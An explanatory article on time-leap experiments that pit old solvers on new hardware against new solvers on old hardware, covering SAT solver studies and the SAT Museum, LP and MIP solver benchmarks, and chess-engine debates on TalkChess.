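# Time-leap experiments: old solvers on new hardware against new solvers on old hardware

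## What is a time-leap experiment?

A time-leap experiment compares old software running on a new computer with new software running on an old computer. People run these experiments to find out how much of the progress in a field of computing came from faster computers and how much from better software.

Robert Bixby, a mathematician and co-founder of the optimisation software company Gurobi, likes to close talks with a choice between an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old machine. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2015) compared 1991 with the present on industrial planning problems and said the new program on the old machine would be about 400 times faster. A later version of the talk (Bixby, 2017) lowered the factor to about 300. Bixby seems to have calculated both factors, without running anything on a 1991 machine, by dividing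 the speedup from software alone (over 1.1 million times in 2015 and over 1.3 million in 2017) by an estimate of the speedup from hardware (roughly 2,750 and 4,300 times). This calculation is valid only if a new program keeps its whole advantage on an old machine, which can be tested only by running it on one.

### The four cells

Two programs and two machines make four pairings.

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
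|---|---|---|
| **Old software** | native pairing of the old period | old-on-new |
| **New software** | new-on-old | native pairing of the new period |

A native pairing is software running on hardware of its own period. Ordinary progress goes from an old native pairing to a new one. A user who replaced both the computer and the program every few years could not tell which purchase had helped more. A time-leap experiment compares an old solver on new hardware with a new solver on old hardware.

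Suppose the old program solves 40 test problems on the old computer and 60 on the new one, while the new program solves 70 on the old computer and 120 on the new one. New-on-old beats old-on-new by 70 to 60, so software wins the time leap. The native pairings, old-on-old and new-on-new, give the total gain of 80 problems. New hardware alone adds 20 and new software alone adds 30. The remaining 30 are the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when new software runs on new hardware. How to divide the interaction between hardware and software is a separate question.

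Progress in hardware and progress in solvers probably interact, since programmers write for the machines they have. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) concede that nobody can separate the two entirely, because algorithm engineers exploit new hardware features and the demands of modern algorithms can guide hardware designers.

### What the programs do

Researchers and hobbyists have run time-leap experiments mainly on three kinds of program, all of which search through huge numbers of possibilities. A faster computer gets through more possibilities per second, while a better program skips more of them.

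A SAT solver works on the propositional satisfiability problem: given a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, is there a way to set them that makes the whole formula true? Take this one:

(not x or y) and (not x or not y) and (x or z)

Each bracket is a clause, and every clause must be true. A solver might start by setting x to true. The first clause then forces y to be true and the second forces y to be false, which is a contradiction. The solver goes back and sets x to false, the third clause forces z to be true, and this gives a solution. The DPLL algorithm combines this backtracking search with the forced steps. It was the dominant complete method in the early 1990s ("complete" means that it can also prove that no solution exists).

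Solvers of the late 1990s added conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After a dead end, the solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a new clause that rules them out, in this case "not x". This saves nothing with three variables, but in a formula with thousands, a plain backtracking solver may change an earlier, unrelated guess and run into the same dead end repeatedly. The stored clause rules it out at once. According to Fichte and colleagues, clause learning and a few companion techniques made so large a difference that people often speak of a "CDCL Revolution".

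A linear program (LP) is a planning problem, not a piece of computer code. Its goal and limits are all sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. In standard notation, the problem is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax = b and l ≤ x ≤ u, where x is the list of quantities to choose, c holds their weights in the goal, A and b express the limits on resources, and l and u are the lowest and highest values allowed. The classic method is the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The first problem solved with it had 9 constraints and 77 variables and took 120 man-days by hand. A mixed-integer program (MIP) also requires some or all of the quantities to be whole numbers, which makes it much harder to solve.

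Say a lorry can carry 5 tonnes. A machine of type A weighs 2 tonnes and brings a profit of 3; type B weighs 3 tonnes and brings 4. If one could load fractions of a machine, the best load would be two and a half As, for a profit of 7.5. That is the LP. Rounding down to two As gives 6, which turns out not to be the best whole-number load. The standard method, branch and bound, finds the best one by splitting the problem:

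- Either the load has at least three As, which is too heavy, or it has at most two. With at most two, the best fractional load is two As and a third of a B, worth about 7.33.
- So the solver splits again, on B. Without any B, the profit is at most 6. With at least one B, the best load is one machine of each type, worth 7, and it is already in whole numbers.

The value of each fractional solution is an upper limit on the values in its branch. The limit is 6 for the branch without a B, so the solver discards that branch and stops at 7.

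Bixby's slides also contain a tiny problem on which the method fails: maximise x + y + z, where 2x + 2y ≤ 1, z = 0, and x and y may be any whole numbers, positive or negative. A person can easily see that the answer is 0, because x + y is a whole number and can't exceed one half. The older method, branch and bound on its own, never finishes, however fast the machine, because x and y can grow without limit in opposite directions while the best value with fractions allowed stays at one half. A code that first simplifies the problem, a step known as presolve, solves it immediately.

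A chess engine searches a tree of moves. It tries each of its own moves, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, down to some depth measured in plies (one ply is one move by one side). At the end of each line, an evaluation function scores the position based on material and other factors, such as king safety. The engine then works back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move. The positions it examines are called nodes.

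At every ply, the tree multiplies by the number of moves that a program effectively considers per position. In *Hardware vs Software*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, CRoberson put this number at 40 for plain search and 6 with alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that one good reply has already refuted. The number was 4 for programs of the early 1990s and 2 by 2008. At a depth of 20 plies, going from 4 to 2 shrinks the tree by a factor of 4²⁰/2²⁰ = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

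Search depth is surely a poor common measure, so that result doesn't establish a millionfold gain from software. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess programs Cray Blitz and Crafty and posts as "bob", objected that later programs reach such depths by cutting more corners, so that a ply now contains more errors than it did 20 years earlier. Node counts have a similar weakness, since a node takes more work in one program than in another. Comparing two engines therefore requires having them play games.

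### Yardsticks

The usual measure for SAT solvers is the number of problems solved within a time limit. Fichte and colleagues used 200 formulas and allowed 900 seconds for each, the default in SAT competitions. This measure works well even when a solver never finishes some of the problems. But it depends heavily on the choice of problems, because every solver will solve nearly all of an easy set, and the old solvers will solve none of a very hard one.

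With optimisation codes, researchers more often compare running times. Thorsten Koch, who co-wrote *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), calls this the "easy (naïve?)" answer in slides on that study. Times can range from a fraction of a second to days, so the slowest few problems largely determine an ordinary average. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers, reduces their influence. If a new code is 100 times faster on one problem and no faster on another, the geometric mean of the two speed-ups is √(100 × 1) = 10, while the ordinary average is 50.5. Unfinished problems have no running time, so many testers enter the time limit instead, which understates how slow the slower program is.

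When several solvers represent one period, the experiment can combine them into a virtual best solver, an imaginary solver that takes, for each problem, the best result of any solver in the group. If one solver solves problems 1 and 2 and another solves 2 and 3, the virtual best solver solves all three. This favours groups whose members have different strengths, and it can change the outcome. In the SAT experiment, Fichte and colleagues found that the new solvers on old hardware had a slight lead when solvers were compared individually, but only tied when virtual best solvers were compared.

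Chess engines have Elo ratings. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings. In one of the tests that Hyatt posted to CRoberson's thread, the engine Glaurung 2.1 was rated 2695 and its opponents averaged 2585, a difference of 110 points. The formula gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.275)), or about 0.65, and Glaurung scored 65% over 62,256 games. The ratings come from those same games, so this example illustrates the scale but doesn't test it.

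The rating scale works badly across large gaps in strength, which is a problem when the programs are decades apart. Hyatt gave the example of an engine that loses every game to opponents rated 2800. Those results don't show whether the engine is rated 2200 or 1000. Adding opponents of intermediate strength solves this. michiguel, in *Hardware vs Software*, compared it to measuring a building storey by storey and adding up the heights.

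### Where the design came from

The TalkChess thread grew out of a conversation at a 2008 tournament, where Hyatt had argued that hardware had contributed more than software to the progress of the previous 20 years. A user called Don urged the others to bring back the old machines and was ready to bet that ten-year-old programs on current computers would beat current programs on ten-year-old computers. Uri Blass expected the opposite and proposed a simple time-leap match in which Rybka 3, then the strongest engine, would run on hardware from 2000 against any program from 2000 or earlier on then-current hardware.

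In *Hardware vs Software*, Hyatt, posting as bob, proposed running a program from 2000 and its 2009 version on both 2000 and 2009 hardware, with all four combinations playing the same fixed opponent. A user called Dirt objected that tracking one program shows only how that program advanced, and that the fair comparison is between the best program of each period. The objection has force, but the best program at a given moment may be an outlier, as Don thought Rybka was.

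The proposal dates from about January 2009, since another post by Hyatt (username "bob"), further down the thread, was edited on 13 January. In that post he suggested simulating the old hardware by giving a program one two-hundredth of the thinking time, because he estimated that a quad-core computer of 2008 searched about 200 times as many nodes per second as a Pentium II of 1998.

The SAT researchers credit the idea to Stiller (2015), *Planet der Algorithmen*, a popular German book on algorithms. Stiller imagines two teams in 1990 that have the same integer program to solve and can each briefly visit 2014. Team 1 brings back a laptop, runs the best method of 1990 on it, and finishes 6,500 times faster than anyone could have in 1990 without time travel. Team 2 brings back the best method of 2014, runs it on the old computer, and finishes 870,000 times faster. With that speedup, a problem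 that takes the new method one minute would take the old method about 20 months on the same machine. The speedup from better software is more than 100 times the speedup from better hardware.

Stiller gives no figure for the fourth cell, the 2014 method on the 2014 laptop. If the two gains multiply, it would be about 5.7 billion. An earlier study by Bixby, quoted in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, multiplies the gains in this way, combining three orders of magnitude from machines with three from algorithms to get six. Fichte and colleagues carried out the thought experiment on a computer from 1999 and called it a "Time Leap Challenge".

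In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 for a chess version. He wanted to know how easily software improves, as a guide to what might happen once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. In his request, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the tester keeps one engine on its native hardware and adjusts the other's computing power until the two are level, rather than fixing both machines and seeing which engine wins. The result is a compute factor, the number of times more computation one program needs to match the other.

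Christiano asked for two time-leap experiments. The first compares the new engine with the old one at the level of computing power the old one was built for. The second measures how much computing power the old engine needs to match the new one on modern hardware, so it also captures adaptation, the part of software progress that makes better use of larger computers. In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old machine's computing power in the first experiment, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new machine's computing power in the second.

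## What happened when SAT solvers were swapped across twenty years?

Fichte and colleagues tested all four combinations of old and new solvers on old and new hardware, using real computers from both periods, and published the results twice. In the 2020 conference paper, software had a slight lead over hardware. For the extended version, dated February 2021, they checked the solvers' answers and dropped two unreliable old solvers, and the result was closer to a draw. The change shows how much the outcome depends on which solvers represent each period.

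### Two computers and 200 formulas

The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999 and 1.5 GB of memory. The new one, which Fichte's group bought in 2019, had two Xeon processors with a base speed of 2.6 GHz and 128 GB of memory. The group had gathered ten systems from friends and colleagues and wanted the oldest one that could run current solvers on a current operating system. That takes at least 1 GB of memory, which ruled out their Pentium II from 1998. They also ran solvers on a Sun machine from about 2000, with very similar results.

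On both computers, each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per formula. Intel computers from around 2002 rarely had more memory than that, and raising the limit to 1 GB made little difference to the solvers tested with it. But the limit kept the new computer from using most of its memory, and its extra processor cores didn't help because the experiment used only sequential solvers, which follow one line of search at a time. The design therefore probably understates how much hardware improved over the period.

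The group needed formulas that were neither too easy nor too hard, so it tested several public collections with Glucose, a modern solver, on a modern computer. DIMACS-2, a collection from a research challenge of 1992 and 1993, was far too easy, since Glucose solved 225 of the 241 formulas, most of them in under a second. SATLIB, with more than 50,000 formulas, was hardly better, at an average of 0.36 seconds per solved formula. Some files from recent competitions were so large that the group saw no way to transfer them to the old computer and run them there.

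The experiment used a benchmark set called set-asp-gauss. Its creators took formulas from the 2009 and 2012 SAT competitions, sorted them by how hard they were in practice, and sampled from them along a bell curve, so that formulas of medium difficulty are the most common. Glucose solved 189 of the 200 formulas on the modern computer, taking 86 seconds on average.

These formulas are newer than all the old solvers in the experiment and older than all the new ones. That may favour the new solvers, since developers test ideas on past competition problems and, as Fichte and colleagues mention, many have tuned their solvers on this set. On the other hand, the set leaves out the enormous formulas of recent competitions, on which the new solvers might have shown a larger advantage. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

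### The first count

The old solvers were Grasp (1996), one of the first to learn clauses, along with zChaff (2001) and siege (2003). The new ones were Glucose (2016) and MapleSat19 and CaDiCaL, which came first and second in the 2019 SAT Race. The table gives the number of formulas each solved, out of 200.

| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
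| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| *Virtual best of the old solvers* | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| *Virtual best of the new solvers* | | 124 | 198 |

On average, the old solvers solved 53 formulas on the old computer, and the new solvers solved 191 on the new one. The results for old solvers on the new computer and new solvers on the old computer both fell between these figures and were much closer to each other.

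By most ways of counting, new-on-old wins. Its average is 94 formulas (281 divided by 3), against 80 for old-on-new (240 divided by 3). Its best solver, Glucose, beats siege by 106 to 93, and even its weakest, MapleSat19, beats zChaff by 77 to 71. One can also set each new solver against each old one and give a point to whichever solved more. Of the nine pairings, the new solvers win eight and lose only one, MapleSat19 against siege. (The published tally was 7 to 1, which leaves out MapleSat19's narrow win over Grasp.)

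The new solvers lose their lead when each side is credited with every formula that at least one of its solvers solved. By this measure, known as the virtual best solver, both sides solved 124 formulas. Pooling helped the old side more. Grasp and zChaff together added 31 formulas to the 93 that siege solved, while CaDiCaL and MapleSat19 added 18 to Glucose's 106. The new solvers apparently failed on the same formulas more often than the old ones did.

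Nobody can know in advance which of the three solvers will succeed on a formula, so matching the virtual best solver means running all three side by side and stopping when one finishes. This takes three times as much computing. The 2019 machine could have run them on separate cores, whereas a user in 1999 would have needed three computers. If anything, then, the tie at 124 overstates how well the old hardware did.

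The averages also hide large differences between the old solvers. Twenty years of hardware progress let siege solve 56 more formulas, zChaff 23 more and Grasp only 3 more. Siege plausibly gained so much because its author designed it to use a processor's cache well, and caches, the small, fast memory next to the computing units, have grown a great deal. Grasp was easily the best of the old solvers on the 1999 computer, but oddly, it solved almost the same number on a vastly faster machine.

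### Wrong answers and a recount

Nobody checked the solvers' answers for the first count. When a solver outputs "satisfiable", it can also supply the values of the variables, which a short program can check. "Unsatisfiable" is harder to check because it requires a proof, and the old solvers didn't write proofs. But if two solvers give opposite answers to the same formula, one of them must be wrong.

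In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) found contradictions in the time-leap data. For one unsatisfiable formula from the 2012 competition, ZChaff output "satisfiable" within a tenth of a second, before guessing the value of any variable, and Grasp gave the same wrong answer. Biere and colleagues counted nine more contradictions among the old solvers on new hardware and seven among the new solvers on the old Sun machine. They called the experiment "bogus" and argued that correct counting would make software look much better. The errors were real, though Biere has a stake in the comparison because he wrote CaDiCaL.

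They had also repaired many of these old programs themselves, which gave them an idea of where the errors came from. Several programs had fixed limits in the part that reads the input file, and some silently cut off any clause that was too long. A solver that misreads a formula may finish at once even on a slow computer. This would explain why Grasp gained so little from new hardware, though nobody has gone through the 73 formulas to confirm it. A repaired Grasp came last or second to last on all six problem sets that Biere and colleagues tried, well behind Chaff, the research solver from which zChaff descends. In the time leap Grasp had beaten zChaff on both machines, so the figure of 3 formulas in twenty years is probably an artefact of these errors.

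In the extended version, published two years before this criticism, Fichte and colleagues compared each solver's output with the correct answer. They excluded Grasp because a bug in its input reader made it unpredictable, and zChaff because it gave 9 wrong answers. They replaced them with Forklift and Jerusat, both from 2003, and kept Jerusat despite one wrong answer on another machine. They also ran the new computer at its base speed of 2.6 GHz, instead of the 3.0 GHz used in the first count, to make the results easier to reproduce.

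| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| *Virtual best of the old solvers* | | 53 | 134 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| *Virtual best of the new solvers* | | 124 | 198 |

With Grasp excluded, every old solver gains substantially from new hardware. Jerusat solves 33 more formulas, siege 53 more and Forklift 62 more. The comparison between old solvers on new hardware and new solvers on old hardware also changes. In the next table, the figure for new solvers on old hardware always comes first.

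| Way of comparing | First count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Average solver | 93.7 to 80 | 92.3 to 90.7 |
| Best solver | 106 to 93 | 105 to 105 |
| Weakest solver | 77 to 71 | 72 to 71 |
| Pairings won | 8 to 1 | 5 to 3, with one tie |
| Virtual best solver | 124 to 124 | 124 to 134 |

So the corrected experiment is a draw, with hardware ahead by 10 formulas if one goes by the virtual best solvers. The text of the extended version still speaks of a slight advantage for software, and still says that software clearly wins on best, worst and average solver. Its own table doesn't bear this out. (Its tally of pairings, 4 to 3, again misses a win for MapleSat19, this time over Jerusat.)

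Biere and colleagues had expected the correction to help software. It would have if the group had kept the same solvers and only the errors had been removed, since zChaff's total on the new computer fell to 62 formulas in the recount. But Forklift is much stronger than either of the solvers that were dropped, and the 105 formulas it solved more than made up for the removed errors.

A lead of a few formulas doesn't mean much, judging by how the counts changed between the two versions. Siege's count rose from 37 formulas to 43 and MapleSat19's fell from 77 to 72, although both versions used the same 1999 computer. The solvers within each side also differ from one another far more (a standard deviation of 18 formulas) than the two sides' averages do.

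The choice of solvers matters more still. A 2004 release of siege, included in the recount as an extra, solved 116 formulas on the new computer, more than any new solver managed on the old one. If it had replaced the 2003 release, old-on-new would have won on average too, by 97 to 92. The 116 is somewhat suspect, though, because the same release solved only 93 in the first count, at a higher clock speed. The new side could also have done better, since the group chose the new solvers for their performance on modern hardware. On the old computer, the 2013 version of Lingeling, also a competition winner, solved 85 formulas, while MapleSat19, the 2019 champion, solved 72. The reasons for MapleSat19's poor result are covered in the discussion of running software on machines from another period.

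### Which generation of software made the difference?

All six solvers in either count learn clauses, so the experiment starts after the largest step in the history of SAT solving, the move from plain backtracking (DPLL) to clause learning (CDCL). Fichte and colleagues also tested older programs but left them out of the contest because they solved so few formulas. Of the 200 formulas, satz (1998) solved 9 on the 2019 computer and SATO, which the study lists under 2000, solved 19. These two programs are closer in age to the Pentium III than the 2003 solvers are. The new solvers on the old computer solved between 72 and 105 formulas, so they would have beaten both programs by a wide margin.

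One might object that old programs differ from new ones in many ways besides the algorithm, including plain quality of coding. For this reason the group included a set of solvers by Donald Knuth, who wrote them to illustrate successive periods of SAT solving in *The Art of Computer Programming*. The same person wrote them all in the same style, without tricks for particular hardware, so the differences between them come mostly from the algorithms. SAT10 uses plain DPLL. SAT11 adds look-ahead, which means that it tries out several variables before it decides which one to branch on. SAT13 learns clauses. A separate program, SAT12, simplifies the formula beforehand and can go in front of any of them. These are the results of the recount:

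| Knuth's solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| SAT10 (DPLL) | 6 | 6 |
| SAT10 with simplification | 12 | 12 |
| SAT11 (look-ahead) | 16 | 19 |
| SAT11 with simplification | 16 | 23 |
| SAT13 (clause learning) | 30 | 98 |
| SAT13 with simplification | 36 | 111 |

Twenty years of hardware improvements didn't increase the number of formulas that plain DPLL (SAT10) solved, but more than tripled the number for clause learning (SAT13). Within a time limit, a faster computer helps only with formulas that narrowly miss the limit on the slower one. For example, if the limit is 15 minutes, a computer 20 times as fast gains the formulas that take the old one between 15 minutes and 5 hours. There were 68 such formulas for SAT13. There seem to have been none for SAT10, for which each formula was either easy or hopeless. A search that would take a million years on the old computer still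 takes 50,000 on the faster one.

The table also allows a smaller time-leap comparison, between programs written by the same author in the same style. Clause learning on the 1999 computer solved 30 formulas, while DPLL on the 2019 computer solved 6, or 19 with look-ahead, so the better algorithm clearly mattered more than the faster computer. In the first count, SAT10 with simplification solved 45 formulas on the new computer, which made DPLL look surprisingly strong, but in the recount it solved 12.

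Most of the improvement from the solvers of 2003 to the newest ones had already happened by 2008, the year of the popular version of MiniSat. In the recount, that version solved 83 formulas on the 1999 computer and 173 on the 2019 one. The solvers of 2003 averaged 41 and 91, and the newest solvers averaged 92 and 186. MiniSat on the 1999 computer came fairly close to the average of the 2003 solvers on the 2019 computer, so about five years of software progress helped nearly as much as twenty years of hardware progress.

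MiniSat left only 27 of the 200 formulas unsolved on the new computer, so its successors had little room to improve there, and their small gains don't show that progress nearly stopped in 2008. But the lack of room can't explain the modest gains on the old computer, where Glucose solved 22 more formulas than MiniSat and MapleSat19 solved fewer than MiniSat.

Three of the people behind the time leap later made a stronger claim. In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) wrote that hardware makes old solvers faster but that algorithmic progress "dominates". The comparison between 2003 and 2019 doesn't show this, but the claim holds for the longer period that includes the arrival of clause learning. Fichte and colleagues report that the clause-learning solvers of around 2001 were up to 100 times faster than any other approach on formulas from bounded model checking,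 a way of searching for errors in circuits and programs.

### The years in between: the SAT Museum

An experiment with two endpoints can't show when the progress happened, and 200 formulas of middling difficulty can't separate solvers that all solve more than 180 of them. The SAT Museum addresses both problems. For this project, Biere and colleagues collected the winners of the SAT competitions since 1992, along with a few other historic solvers. They repaired the programs to work with a modern compiler and ran them all on identical computers from 2016, giving each solver 5,000 seconds per formula and up to 127 GB of memory. The original study used 2,000 formulas from six competitions between 2002 and 2022, and after the repairs no two solvers contradicted each other on any of them.

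A later talk, *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024), added more problem sets and gave exact counts. The table lists some of the solvers. The problem set in the last column comes from the anniversary track of the 2022 competition.

| Solver | 2004 set (324 formulas) | 2022 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 9 | 14 | 831 |
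| Grasp (1997) | 5 | 7 | 795 |
| zChaff (2004) | 113 | 32 | 1,890 |
| SatElite-GTI (2005) | 165 | 148 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 210 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Glucose (2011) | 246 | 191 | 3,214 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 239 | 205 | 3,470 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 247 | 237 | 3,570 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 255 | 245 | 3,703 |
| Kissat (2020) | 264 | 276 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 264 | 284 | 3,953 |

Newer solvers generally solve more problems, whichever year the problems come from. Biere and colleagues describe slow improvement in most years, with a larger jump every three to five years.

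An early jump came between Grasp, which solved 7 formulas of the 2022 set, and Chaff, which solved 47. Both learn clauses, but Chaff does the routine work of the search with much less computation. A clause forces a value only when all but one of its parts are false, so Chaff watches just two parts of each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. Unlike Grasp, Chaff also favours variables involved in recent dead ends when it chooses the next one.

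The next jump came in 2005 with preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search begins. That year's winner, SatElite-GTI, runs a preprocessor and then MiniSat. The preprocessor's main technique is removing variables. Suppose x occurs in only two clauses, (x or a) and (not x or b). Whatever value x has, a or b must be true, so the preprocessor can remove x by replacing both clauses with (a or b). It removes a variable only if this doesn't increase the number of clauses. On the 2022 set, SatElite-GTI solved 148 formulas, while BerkMin, a leading solver of 2003, solved 77.

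A third jump appears in 2016 on the older problem sets and in 2019 on some of the newer ones. Biere and colleagues attribute it to a combination of techniques, including more aggressive removal of variables and short bursts of local search, in which the solver guesses a value for every variable and then flips one value at a time to satisfy more clauses.

The museum's results also show progress between 2016 and 2019 that didn't appear in the time leap because its 200 formulas were too easy. Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19 solved nearly the same number of those formulas on the 2019 computer (188, 184 and 187). On the harder 2022 competition set, they solved 208, 266 and 245.

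The museum can't replace the time leap, because it ran every program on modern hardware and so covers only one column of the four-cell table. Its counts measure software progress at one level of computing power, not how much the same solvers would have gained or lost on an old machine. The ranking might well change there, since MiniSat from 2008 beat the 2019 champion on the Pentium III, which never happens in the museum. Most of the museum's runs could not have taken place on that computer, given a time limit over five times as long and a memory limit 85 times the size of its memory.

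### Has there been a breakthrough since?

The museum began partly as an argument over whether SAT solvers were still improving much. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who created Grasp, have both said that SAT solving has seen no major breakthrough in performance in close to two decades, Marques-Silva in a 2019 talk and Sakallah at a 2023 seminar. Biere and colleagues consider this disproved. On the 2022 set, BerkMin from 2003 solved 77 formulas and the 2021 winner solved 284.

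The researchers name two weaknesses in their own case. All of them organise the competitions or take part in them, so they have an interest in finding that solvers keep improving. Developers also tune each new solver on problems from earlier years, which gives it an advantage on those problems. The researchers respond that the trend is the same on problems from many different years. That is fairly convincing for the long trend, but less so for small differences between recent winners, which can depend heavily on the problem set. The 2023 champion, SBVA-CaDiCaL, led the 2022 winner by 285 to 232 on the 2023 problems but trailed it by 272 to 281 on the 2022 problems. Since participants supply many of the problems themselves, Biere and colleagues asked in their talk whether this had biased the 2023 results.

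Many applications, however, call a SAT solver thousands of times on slightly different formulas, so its speed on a single hard formula matters less. Marques-Silva and two colleagues tested competition winners from 2016 to 2020 inside programs of this kind, which solve an optimisation version of SAT. Biere and colleagues report that the tests showed no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of problems. In a later study of a different task that also calls the solver repeatedly, CaDiCaL performed far better than MiniSat.

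Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a breakthrough. The number of formulas solved on the anniversary set has risen by about 30% since MiniSat, so solvers haven't stagnated, even if one starts as late as 2008. But the later winners still rely on clause learning, and none of the improvements after 2005 looks as large as those that came with Chaff and with preprocessing. Someone who defines a breakthrough as a new method that makes the old ones obsolete can therefore accept all the museum's results and still think there hasn't been one.

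Solvers have kept improving. A new version of Kissat solved 301 formulas from the 2022 set, where the previous best was 284, in tests that Biere and colleagues presented in May 2024. That year a new Kissat won all three gold medals in the main track, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas. Solvers must now support every answer of "unsatisfiable" with a proof that a separate program can check, and a single wrong solution disqualifies them, so zChaff would not qualify today.

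The July 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds interchangeable parts of a formula so the solver doesn't have to search each one. It solved 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, a research group that competes in the parallel tracks. This count can't be compared directly with the earlier 327, because the problems change every year. The SAT Competition rules for 2026 required each team to submit 20 new problems, at least ten of them too hard for MiniSat to solve in a minute.

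## What do old and new integer programming codes show?

Researchers have run only part of a time-leap experiment with solvers for linear programs (LPs) and mixed-integer programs (MIPs). For *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Thorsten Koch, Timo Berthold, Jaap Pedersen and Charlie Vanaret ran solvers from both ends of that period on one modern computer and measured the gain from hardware separately. They found that hardware had become about 20 times faster, while software had become about 9 times faster on LPs and 50 times faster on MIPs. But the software averages cover only problems that both generations of solvers could finish. The old solvers failed on most of the MIPs, even with a day for each problem.

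### The missing cell

No current solver runs on a 32-bit computer from 2001, so there are no results for new solvers on old hardware. Current codes are 64-bit programs, and some use processor instructions that didn't exist then. The leading LP and MIP codes are commercial products distributed only as binaries, so users can't try to compile them for an old machine, as they can with most academic SAT solvers, which come with source code.

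Working copies of the old codes were also hard to find, and the 32-bit binaries failed on one of the group's newer systems. IBM, FICO and MOSEK, which own the three old codes in the study, supplied the versions the group used. Koch's group describes 20 years as borderline for this kind of comparison.

The old computer was an 870 MHz Pentium III. The old codes ran on it, but one problem took them more than 32 hours, so the group tried only a selection of MIPs there. The table shows three of the nine results the group published, including the smallest and the largest speed-up. It compares old solvers on the Pentium III with new ones on a Core i7 with eight cores. Nodes are the subproblems that the branch-and-bound search examines.

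| Problem | Old solvers, Pentium III | New solvers, Core i7 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 54 s (131 nodes) | 1.62 s (24 nodes) | 33 |
| air05 | 440 s (1,961 nodes) | 2.11 s (2,189 nodes) | 209 |
| neos1171737 | 116,745 s (28,354 nodes) | 2.67 s (1 node) | 43,725 |

The largest speed-up is more than 1,000 times the smallest. On nw04, the old and new solvers both needed about two seconds on the i7, so nearly all of the gain came from the computer. On air05, the new solvers examined slightly more nodes than the old ones but processed them over 200 times as fast. On neos1171737, the new solvers didn't have to branch at all, so the gain must come largely from software.

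### How much faster did the hardware get?

Running the same program on both computers isolates the effect of the hardware. Koch's group did this with two LP methods that put different demands on a machine.

One was the barrier method, also called the interior-point method. It moves through the interior of the region of permitted solutions, while the simplex algorithm follows the edges from corner to corner. The barrier method takes fewer steps, but each requires solving a large system of equations. The group ran the barrier code of CPLEX 7, a commercial solver from 2000, on 33 LPs, using a single core. The i7 was 21 times faster on average, with individual speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times.

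The other was the network simplex, a form of the simplex algorithm that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. In Koch's slides, the average time for 16 such problems fell from 1,146 seconds on the Pentium III to 56 on the i7, a factor of about 20. CPLEX 12.10, from 2019, also averaged 56 seconds on the i7 and needed exactly as many steps as CPLEX 7 on every problem. This part of the code had apparently not changed in two decades, which makes it a good test of hardware. The equal times also suggest that newer compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, added little speed.

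These figures, including the factor of 20, are for one sequential program on an otherwise idle computer. When the group kept the rest of the i7 busy with a memory-intensive program, the average rose to 121 seconds, and the gain over the Pentium III fell to about 9.5 times. The network simplex depends heavily on how fast data arrive from memory, which all eight cores share. Eight copies of the program, each running at this reduced speed, would still do about 75 times the work of the old computer in total.

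It also leaves out the growth of memory, since the test problems had to fit on the old computer. The choice of a Pentium III works in the other direction, because faster 1.5 GHz Pentium 4s were already on sale in 2001. The i7 also changes its clock speed with the load, and the group found that running times often varied by 25% or more. So 20 is a rough figure.

### How much faster did the codes get?

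For the software measurement, all solvers ran on the i7 with default settings. The old solvers were CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) and, for LPs only, MOSEK 3.2 (2003). The new ones were CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, all from 2019 or 2020. The LP tests also included COPT, a Chinese solver, and newer versions of MOSEK.

Koch's group compared the virtual best solver of each side, taking that side's fastest result on each problem. This choice matters a great deal because, in earlier tests, the three main commercial solvers were about equally fast on average, but on individual problems the fastest could be 1,000 times as fast as the slowest.

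The group calculated the speed-ups as shifted geometric means, adding one second to every running time so that tiny differences between very short runs would not distort the result. The old side never won. The new side was about 9 times faster on the 56 LPs (out of 60) that both sides solved within 24 hours, and about 50 times faster on the 105 MIPs (out of 339) that both solved.

A factor of 50 over 20 years is about 22% a year, compared with about 12% for LP software and 16% for hardware. If the new codes had kept their full advantage on the Pentium III, software would have won the time leap by 50 to 20 on MIPs, and hardware by 20 to 9 on LPs.

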